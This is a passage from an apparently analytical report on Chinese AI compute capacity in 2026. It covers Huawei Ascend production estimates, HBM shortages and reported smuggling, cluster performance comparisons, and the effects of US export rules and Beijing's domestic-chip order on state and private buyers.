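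The improvement at the largest operators may not extend to small municipal centres, for which there is no comparable figure from 2026. It is uneven even among the carriers, as China Unicom's computing-service revenue grew by only 9%. China Unicom says it has trained models at scale across different regions and types of chip, which would make scattered sites far more useful. But it does not name the models or give a chip count or speed, so the claim is hard to assess. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was still calling for Chinese hardware and software to move from "usable" to "easy to use", almost the same words Caijing had used about Chinese AI chips in 2024.

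### Who uses state capacity

Government bodies and state-owned companies have traditionally been the main customers of the carriers' clouds, according to MERICS. Cities also use local centres for their own services. Qingyang's government, for example, runs a DeepSeek model to answer administrative requests. Officials also want small companies to use more of the capacity, and are trying out "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" to sell it in small amounts.

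Local announcements can exaggerate how much AI developers depend on these centres. Hanso argues that the hub programme supports DeepSeek's training and inference, and cites the launch of a DeepSeek model at the Wuhu cluster. Anyone can download and run that model, so the launch shows that Wuhu had suitable machines. It doesn't show that DeepSeek trained the model there or rents computing from the state.

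Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Ma, who directs the think tank Carnegie China, writes that this may be partly because Chinese technology firms rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own. He offers no figures for this and says that the spending gap needs further study.

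The suggestion is plausible for buildings. ByteDance rents nearly all the data-centre space it occupies in China, and the carriers have far more space and power than their own AI chips need. China Mobile earned 19 billion yuan from data centres in the first half of 2026, more than three times its revenue from AI computing services. Within that, revenue from AI data centres rose by 486%. Large private firms are the most likely tenants for these sites, although China Mobile doesn't name its customers. A firm that rents a building avoids a large capital expense and still owns the chips inside.

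It is much less likely that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rely on state-owned chips as much as on their own. Their estimated holdings in mainland China total 250,000 to 540,000 H100e, even without their Ascends, and equal reliance would mean renting at least that much from the state. The three state carriers together have about 231,000 H100e, some of it leased from others, and they also have to serve ministries, state companies and their own models. Municipal centres could add to the supply, but many are too small or too awkward for a company of ByteDance's size to use.

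## Huawei's Ascend chips: output, performance and buyers

The supply of Chinese chips limits how fast state laboratories, carriers and city governments can build clusters, and private firms now want the same chips. Huawei supplies most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips providing about 880,000 H100e of computing power. Huawei's earlier sales total about 701,000 H100e, so it would produce more AI compute in 2026 than in all previous years combined. That would be less than 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which Epoch AI puts at 23 million H100e.

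### From wafer to finished chip

An Ascend 910C contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is a pile of thin memory dies, placed right beside the logic dies so that thousands of short wires can carry data between them. A packaging company mounts all the parts on one base, and a shortage of any part delays the whole chip.

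Huawei got many of its early logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan, using a shell company to get around US rules. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910C chips. Production has since moved to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing machines.

A large share of SMIC's dies don't work. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates that only 5 to 20% of SMIC's Ascend dies are usable. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives a looser figure of under 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Larger dies fail more often because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, as in an example from Epoch AI, the same defect rate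 would leave about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies working and 35% of the newer Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies.

SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. Most wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 will therefore become chips in 2027.

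Patel and colleagues concluded that logic dies were no longer the main limit on Huawei's output. They estimated that Huawei had enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. It finished only 805,000 chips because it did not have enough high-bandwidth memory for the rest.

HBM is much harder to make than ordinary memory, because manufacturers have to etch tiny vertical connections through each die and stack the dies precisely. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. In December 2024 the US government announced a ban on HBM sales to China and gave companies four weeks to comply fully. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks, more than half of the 13 million that Chinese companies stockpiled. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was only starting to produce HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to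 make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

### The 1.5 million chips of 2026

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. The H100e column below shows Epoch AI's unit counts multiplied by 0.77 for the 910C and 0.505 for the 950.

| Chip | Units | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 379,000 |
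| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 331,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 871,000 |

Because HBM is scarce, Huawei split the 950 into two versions that use the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR has cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C, and Huawei intends it for prefill, where bandwidth matters less. The 950DT has HBM-class memory at 4 terabytes per second, slightly faster than an H100's, and suits decode. A buyer who can get only the 950PR will have a poor chip for generating long answers.

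The 910C row depends on what remained of the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 80% of packaged chips work. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight, so by the end of 2025 Huawei had used:

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would support 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds another 150,000 chips, assuming that HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its stockpile to make them.

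About a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 therefore use foreign memory, but they provide 43% of the computing power. Many of the 910Cs probably also contain TSMC dies. Only 16% of the chips made that year use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out during 2026, and estimates that with Chinese HBM alone Huawei would reach only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028.

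Parts of the estimate are weak. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The Wall Street Journal also reported a total of 1.5 million, but that was the number Huawei expected to ship, so it doesn't confirm that Huawei made that many.

The figure for Chinese HBM is in more doubt. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier. If CXMT and XMC fell far short, Huawei would lose up to 121,000 H100e and end the year at around 750,000. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei also plans to present a new HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. The new design will not ease the shortage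 until a factory can make it in large numbers.

Smuggling is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI assumed that the unusually high revenue of two Samsung memory distributors that allegedly supply China came from smuggling, and converted it into memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker says the price of one unit rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. If the distributors' prices also rose steeply, the same revenue represents far fewer stacks, and the estimate of 80,000 chips is too high.

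The Information also described how Korean HBM reaches China. Packaging firms outside the country attach it to nearly useless processors, because the US rules for such a package depend on its processor. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory, often damaging it. Huawei has reportedly told customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and both Korean companies say they follow the export rules.

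### Lower and higher estimates

IFP's range for Huawei's 2026 output is 62,000 to 160,000 "B300-equivalents", named after a recent Nvidia chip. IFP treats 6.89 million B300s as equal to 26.1 million H100s, or 3.79 H100s each. This is higher than the 2.5 used elsewhere for Blackwell chips because IFP's measure gives credit for the B300's very fast 4-bit arithmetic. Converting back at IFP's own ratio gives:

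62,000 × 3.79 ≈ 235,000 H100e

160,000 × 3.79 ≈ 606,000 H100e

Even the top of this range is about 30% below Epoch AI's estimate. The low figure, equivalent to about 310,000 910Cs, comes from SemiAnalysis, which expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 as foreign HBM ran out. Epoch AI's estimate is similar for the chips SemiAnalysis considered, with 240,000 950DTs using Chinese HBM and 80,000 using smuggled HBM. Its total is higher because it also includes 430,000 910Cs made with leftover memory and 750,000 950PRs without HBM. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, ten days before Huawei published a roadmap that included the 950PR.

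McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) uses two scenarios, one million and two million chips in 2026, each split equally between the 910C and the 950. At the ratios above, these come to about 640,000 and 1.3 million H100e. McGuire considered the larger number very aggressive.

US officials used a much higher estimate when they decided to allow H200 sales. They concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. This is very unlikely, because even two million would need 16 million stacks of HBM, more than the entire stockpile at its peak.

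Prices and revenue are also reasons for caution about Epoch AI's number. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card by September 2026. At that price, the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's number would bring in about $12 billion, as much as Huawei reportedly expected from all its AI chips in 2026. That revenue forecast predates the price rises, and Huawei earns no sales revenue from chips it keeps. But many of the 950DTs may also not reach customers until 2027.

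### What a cluster delivers

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Nvidia's nearest equivalent, the NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, PFLOPS | 289 | 180 |
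| Total memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,229 | 576 |
| Link speed per chip, gigabytes per second | 400 | 900 |

The figures in the arithmetic and bandwidth rows are the chip counts multiplied by specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected. The CloudMatrix does 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the NVL72 and has more than twice the memory bandwidth. According to IFP, the best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times as much performance per watt, so the CloudMatrix needs about four times as much power as the NVL72. An operator with cheap electricity and no legal access to Blackwell chips may find the extra power use acceptable.

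Inside a CloudMatrix, copper cables connect the chips in each rack and optical fibres connect the racks. Every chip can communicate with any other at full speed, even when all are sending data at once. Huawei's next design, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, gives this up to link 8,192 chips. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and data travelling between distant chips shares links that can become congested. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, conceded that single Ascends could not match Nvidia's chips but called the SuperPoDs the most powerful in the world, according to IEEE ComSoc. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published measurements of how fast distant chips can communicate.

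Large systems also use up a limited supply quickly. All 320,000 of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

DeepSeek's test, the best known for a single chip, put the 910C at about 60% of an H100 in inference. Blablová and Rahman apply the 60% to the H100's rated speed and conclude that the 910C reached about 80% of its own rated speed. That is hard to believe, because they also cite tests in which the H100 reached only 70 to 75% of its rated speed. Taking 60% of the speed the H100 reached in those tests gives the 910C 420 to 450 trillion operations per second, or 56 to 60% of its rated speed.

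Part of the shortfall comes from software. Developers say CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, crashes often and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to adapt their programs and keep them running. Software can matter more than the chip. In a SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia machine produced nearly five times as many tokens after a change of inference software.

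CANN is likely to improve. Huawei has published much of CANN's code, and the 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, which earlier Ascends did not. In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend tools to match those it had already published for Nvidia chips. Chinese laboratories also have a strong reason to find and fix faults in CANN, because they can't get enough Nvidia chips.

Long training runs are harder to assess because operators publish few measurements of them. Even the efficiency figures for Meituan's run are Cunningham's assumptions. Blablová and Rahman found in mid-2025 that every training run Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand Ascends.

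Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Matching the rated performance of 10,000 B200s takes about 32,000 910Cs, so if each chip were equally reliable, the Ascend cluster would have more than three times as many chip failures. It would also need more switches and optical parts, which fail too. Failures disrupt inference much less than training, because a broken server affects only the requests it is handling.

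Ascend chips are stronger in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, relative to the H100. The 1.5 million chips of 2026 would together have the memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, compared with 880,000 H100e in arithmetic. Buyers that mainly run models for users, such as ByteDance and Tencent, should therefore get more value from Ascends than the H100e figures imply, provided they get enough 910Cs and 950DTs.

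### Who gets the chips

Huawei does not publish a list of buyers. Tenders, leaks and satellite images identify some of them:

| Holder | What is known | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own cloud | Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| iFlytek, China Mobile and others | More than ten clusters of at least 10,000 chips | At least 34,000, if 910Bs |
| China Mobile | Tender for more than 9,200 servers | 12,500–25,000, if 910Bs |
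| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Cloud Brain III when complete | 16,200 |
| DeepSeek | Allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips | 6,600–12,300 |
| ByteDance and Tencent | Huawei is a main domestic supplier | Unknown |

Even if none of these entries overlap, they add up to only about 170,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the Ascends Huawei had sold by the end of 2025.

Known holdings and tenders give a rough ceiling for the state's share. The three carriers had about 231,000 H100e in mid-2026, if all their chips are counted as Ascends. Peng Cheng adds 16,000. The municipal tenders that Caijing counted in 2024 were worth 27.5 billion yuan, enough to buy about 60,000 H100e at China Telecom's apparent cost. The total is about 310,000 H100e, or 44% of the 701,000. The true figure for these bodies should be lower, because the carriers certainly own other chips too and some of their Ascends arrived in 2026.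 But the count leaves out municipal centres from other years, state banks and state-owned industrial companies. More than half of all Ascends have probably gone to private firms and Huawei's own cloud, though the margin is too small to be sure.

Private demand is rising. ByteDance and Tencent buy from Huawei, and ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026) reports that ByteDance was also in talks to buy chips from Baidu. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 950DTs would alone take half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, although DeepSeek does not need them all until later. Alibaba can fall back on its own T-Head chips.

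The shortage has pushed up prices, which helps the richest buyers. The price of a 950DT rose by 20 to 50% in two months, depending on the contract. A carrier with a fixed annual budget can buy 17 to 33% fewer cards after such a rise, while ByteDance and Tencent have been increasing their spending. Huawei has asked customers to find their own HBM, which may favour private firms with contacts abroad, but a listed company such as Tencent takes a serious legal risk if it buys smuggled memory.

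Private firms have kept renting Nvidia chips abroad while they wait. The Chinese business site Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2026 that Tencent had agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle for five years, for roughly $7 billion. If those are B200s, they equal about 250,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Huxiu also cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Huawei will take more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%. Those shares probably exclude chips that Chinese firms use abroad.

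### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei itself has the largest identified holding of Ascends. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a campus near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 81,000 H100e. That is five times as much as Cloud Brain III will have when complete, and more than China Telecom's entire stock of 71,600 in mid-2026. Huawei trains some models, but its main business here is selling chips and cloud computing.

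| Date | Building that opens | Site total, H100e | Power for computing, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 141,000 | 351 |

Epoch AI dates each opening from satellite images that show finished cooling towers and spinning fans. It estimates the type and number of chips from the cooling equipment, company statements and which models were on sale at the time, and concludes that the site uses 910Bs and 910Cs. If all the chips were 910Cs, there would be about 105,000. In 2025 Huawei reserved about 100,000 910Cs for its own cloud. Some may have gone to this site, but no public document links them to it.

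Horinger's weaker chips need more power and capital to provide the same computing capacity. The site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 0.8 at the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, which Epoch AI believes runs on Nvidia chips. Horinger's capital cost is $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e, compared with about $31,000 at Nusajaya. Building 6 would need even more power per H100e. According to one report, it can hold 100,000 Ascend 950s, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill about 76% of that space with 950DTs. These would add only 37,000 H100e but draw another 135 megawatts, although their extra memory bandwidth makes them better at inference than this comparison implies.

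Horinger is inside the Inner Mongolia hub, so official statistics probably count it towards the hub's capacity. In May 2026 it would have accounted for about 15% of the region's 277 EFLOPS. Huawei has not disclosed who rents the machines, and a ministry, a car company and an AI start-up could all be using the site at the same time.

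## What US and Chinese chip rules did to each side

US rules limit which AI chips Chinese customers may buy or rent, and Chinese rules limit which of those they may install. Until November 2026, the US rules rarely distinguished between private firms and state bodies in mainland China, except for institutions on the Entity List. The rules still affected the two sides differently, because private firms had bought more Nvidia chips before each deadline and rented more of them abroad.

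### What Nvidia could still sell

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule in October 2022. The rule used a score now called total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a score of 4,992. Nvidia kept the chip's arithmetic speed, cut its links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold this version as the A800.

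The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 and H800 to China either. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November (BIS, 2023), but in late October the US government told Nvidia to stop shipping the affected chips immediately. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is below one of the thresholds, 2,400.

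Nvidia's legal sales in each period give a rough measure of what each rule did. The chip counts in the table are ChinaTalk's, and the H200 estimate in the last row is Grunewald's.

| Period | Nvidia chips sold legally to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | 198,000 A100s | 63,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s | 155,000 |
| 2024 | About 1 million H20s | 150,000 |
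| January to April 2025 | About 500,000 H20s | 75,000 |
| April 2025 to November 2026 | About 40,000 H200s and very few H20s | 40,000 |

The first rule hardly reduced supply. In the year after it, Chinese customers legally bought about two and a half times as much AI compute as in all previous years combined. Anyone who already owned A100s kept them, including High-Flyer, which had 10,000. Huawei gained little at first because its 910B chip did not reach the market in volume until about 2024.

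The second rule left the yearly total almost unchanged but made the chips much worse for training. The large private firms could still use H20s to serve their many users, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s obtained before the cut-off. Peng Cheng Laboratory lost little because its main machine already used Ascend chips. The state carriers were more exposed. In one China Mobile centre from about 2024, two-thirds of the AI chips were foreign.

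Legal supply did not fall sharply until April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. The large private firms had been buying heavily for months in case of new restrictions, and Tencent told investors in May that it had enough chips for several more generations of models. Huawei benefited most, because its 910C reached volume production that year, just as the licence rule removed its largest legal competitor.

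Washington partly reversed the decision in July 2025, when it said it would license the H20 again. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Yet Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, equivalent to roughly 4,000 chips at $12,000 each. By then the obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip.

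### H200 licences and deliveries

The US government then eased its rules for a better class of chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for chips of the H200's class. Exporters had to check who their customers were, and they could send China no more than half the amount of a product that they sold to US customers.

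By June, the US had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, with a reported limit of 75,000 chips each. Together they could have bought 750,000 H200s, or about 750,000 H100e, far more than all the Nvidia compute China had legally bought until then.

Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 H200s in mainland China by November is about 5% of that limit. Nvidia's revenue suggests a higher number. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its latest quarter. For 40,000 H200s, that would be $60,000 each, not far below the $69,000 that ByteDance's Malaysian partner was due to pay for each B200, a much stronger chip, with servers included. At $30,000 each, a more likely price, the revenue would cover 80,000 H200s.

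The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because some of the chips may have been with server makers outside the mainland when Nvidia booked the sale. Measured in H100 equivalents, even 80,000 would be only about half of the H20s Chinese companies bought in 2024, though the H200 is far better for training.

Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China stopped almost as soon as they became significant. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, announced that the company would no longer ship them. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) adds that Nvidia's forecasts no longer include revenue from these chips. The decision put in doubt a licensing arrangement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US approvals were still in place at the time, so the end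 of the shipments can't be attributed simply to a new US ban.

Chinese policy also explains much of the delay before the shipments. Private firms wanted the chips, and ByteDance alone had planned to spend 100 billion yuan on H200s in 2026. But in May, five months after Washington's decision, Beijing had still not approved the imports.

### Beijing's order on state-funded data centres

A Chinese order created the clearest division between state and private hardware. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel planned purchases. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

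The Chinese order separated the two groups in a way no US rule had. In 2024 China Mobile and ByteDance could both buy H20s, and neither could legally import an H100. After the order, a private firm could at least hope for permission to import an H200, while a new state-funded data centre could not install one even with a US licence.

Whether the order applies depends on who funded a data centre, which is not always its owner. A private company that builds one with a city's money could fall under the order, while a state carrier might argue that a centre it paid for from its own profits does not. Beijing did not publish the order, and it is unclear how much state money makes a project "state-funded". Many Chinese data centres receive some local support, such as cheap land or electricity, so a broad reading would also cover much private computing.

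Government-backed centres already had tacit instructions to prefer Chinese chips, but the order took the choice away from managers of new centres. Customers who needed Nvidia chips had to go elsewhere, which made state-funded centres harder to fill.

Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers gained customers who could not switch back if Nvidia's chips became available again. The three state carriers' computing budgets for 2026, about 81 billion yuan in total, roughly indicate the size of this market, although they also cover buildings and ordinary servers. As of May, ByteDance planned to spend more than 200 billion yuan. The order therefore guaranteed some sales of Chinese chips, but private firms were still the larger potential market.

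Beijing has also put pressure on private buyers. The Information reported in late November 2025 that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. ByteDance could keep running the Nvidia chips in its older ones. The restriction made foreign data centres more attractive to ByteDance, since neither the US ban on exports to China nor the Chinese bar on new installations applied to chips in Johor.

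Beijing was stricter with state-funded projects than with private firms. It delayed private firms' imports and restricted their new buildings but, as far as public reports show, left their existing chips and foreign rentals alone.

### The US rule on offshore rental

Renting chips abroad was legal because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. It gave this advice in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing could therefore use a B200 in a Malaysian data centre, even though an American supplier could not ship one to Beijing.

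For about a year, Chinese companies may also have been able to buy such chips for their own sites abroad. In May 2025 the US government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration, which left it unclear whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department closed this gap with guidance in 2026. The guidance did not require companies to switch off chips that had already arrived, and the number of those chips is unknown.

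BIS released the much broader rule in November 2026, during a scandal over Megaspeed's alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, and the Treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed. In its press release, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

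BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, controls the hardware and does not ban renting computing power as such. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese, wherever its staff and users are.

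A volume becomes significant above a total TPP of 12 million. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. This limit is far below the capacity of the campuses that serve ByteDance. Nusajaya, in Johor, would have about 770 times the limit if Chinese companies used the whole site.

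In about five months, a developer with 758 H100s, just under the limit, could still supply the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. But a run of 10²⁵ operations, like Meituan's, would take it more than a year even if the chips reached 40% of their rated 16-bit speed.

Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies to "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work over a network, so splitting a large order among them does not avoid it. A Chinese company might still rent small amounts from unconnected operators. This would be of little use for training a large model but could work for inference, which divides easily into separate jobs.

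The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for Thai customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign server, because the rule applies however small the share of US content.

One large exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance gains the most because TikTok depends on such a system. The exemption may be hard to enforce because a chip that ranks videos can also train a chatbot, and the operator has to know which one its customer is doing.

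The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The two parts of the rule affect ByteDance's suppliers differently. Oracle, an American company, can still bring chips into Johor without a country licence, but it needs a licence to provide more than about 758 H100e to Chinese customers there. An operator without an American parent needs permission even to import the chips. The rule may push more of the region's business towards American cloud companies but make their largest Chinese customers harder to serve.

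| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for existing data centres to obtain a licence |

The first and third dates come from Morrison Foerster, and the other two from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

How much Chinese firms lose under the rule will depend on the last deadline. A data centre that was already providing them with significant computing power must get a licence by then or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve most or few of them. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

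The American rule of 2026 affected private firms almost entirely. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the start-ups probably use most of the roughly 1 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, while state laboratories and carriers do nearly all their known AI work in China. The Chinese order of 2025 had instead affected state bodies.

### Delayed models and cancelled rentals

Start-ups were the first companies reported to be affected. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026. According to KIberblick, which relays reports by Reuters and The Information, it was now aiming for the end of the year, and the new restrictions could delay the release until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot AI lost all its computing abroad, it could need 12 months or more between its leading models instead of six. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then appear around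 the middle of 2027. Nvidia chips abroad had reportedly been crucial in developing Kimi K4's predecessor.

The rule probably did not cause Z.AI's delay on its own. It took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres have until February to get a licence, so Z.AI can't have lost much installed capacity to it before the model was due. Suppliers may have held back new capacity early because they expected the rule or wanted to avoid trouble. KIberblick names a second cause, new obstacles to "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. All the dates come from unnamed insiders.

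Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). The contract was certainly over the limit, because if it had covered only 330 chips, Moonshot would have been paying about $450,000 for each.

The total effect may be much larger. AIAIAI.FYI, summarising SemiAnalysis, puts the AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. Tencent's reported lease from Oracle, $7 billion for 100,000 chips over five years, offers a price for comparison:

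$12.58 billion ÷ $70,000 ≈ 180,000 chips

If these were B200s, they would equal about 450,000 H100e, more than 40% of the capacity ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies used abroad in spring 2026. But much of this capacity was probably still on order, so the total mainly measures lost growth. Delayed business could also return if BIS grants licences.

### The new budgets for 2027

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, but in early December they were still waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, AsiaOne reports. Tencent may move up to half of its 30 billion yuan budget, and two people told Reuters that it would move most of the rest if it could no longer get Nvidia chips at all.

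The same money buys much less arithmetic from Huawei. Half of Tencent's budget is 15 billion yuan, or about $2.25 billion. At Huawei's September price of at least 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card, and at the Malaysian price for B200s, it would buy:

15 billion yuan ÷ 250,000 = 60,000 Ascend 950DTs ≈ 25,000–31,000 H100e

$2.25 billion ÷ $69,000 ≈ 33,000 B200s ≈ 82,000 H100e

The 60,000 Ascends would give Tencent less than two-fifths of the B200s' computing power, and the true gap is wider because the B200 price includes complete racks. But the Ascends would have about nine-tenths of the B200s' memory bandwidth, so the change would reduce Tencent's capacity for training far more than its capacity for serving users.

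Tencent may not be able to get 60,000 of the cards, which would be almost a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 950DT production in 2026. Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027, though Tencent has said its capital spending will stay at its peak that year. If a firm can neither rent Nvidia chips nor buy enough Ascends, some of its budget will go unspent.

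### TSMC's suspended orders

A third part of the November rule applies to chips that Chinese companies design. Contract chipmakers must presume that an advanced chip is covered by US controls unless they can show otherwise. Before 19 November, TSMC could show this by checking a Chinese design's computing power and other features. The new rule removed that option for designers headquartered in China.

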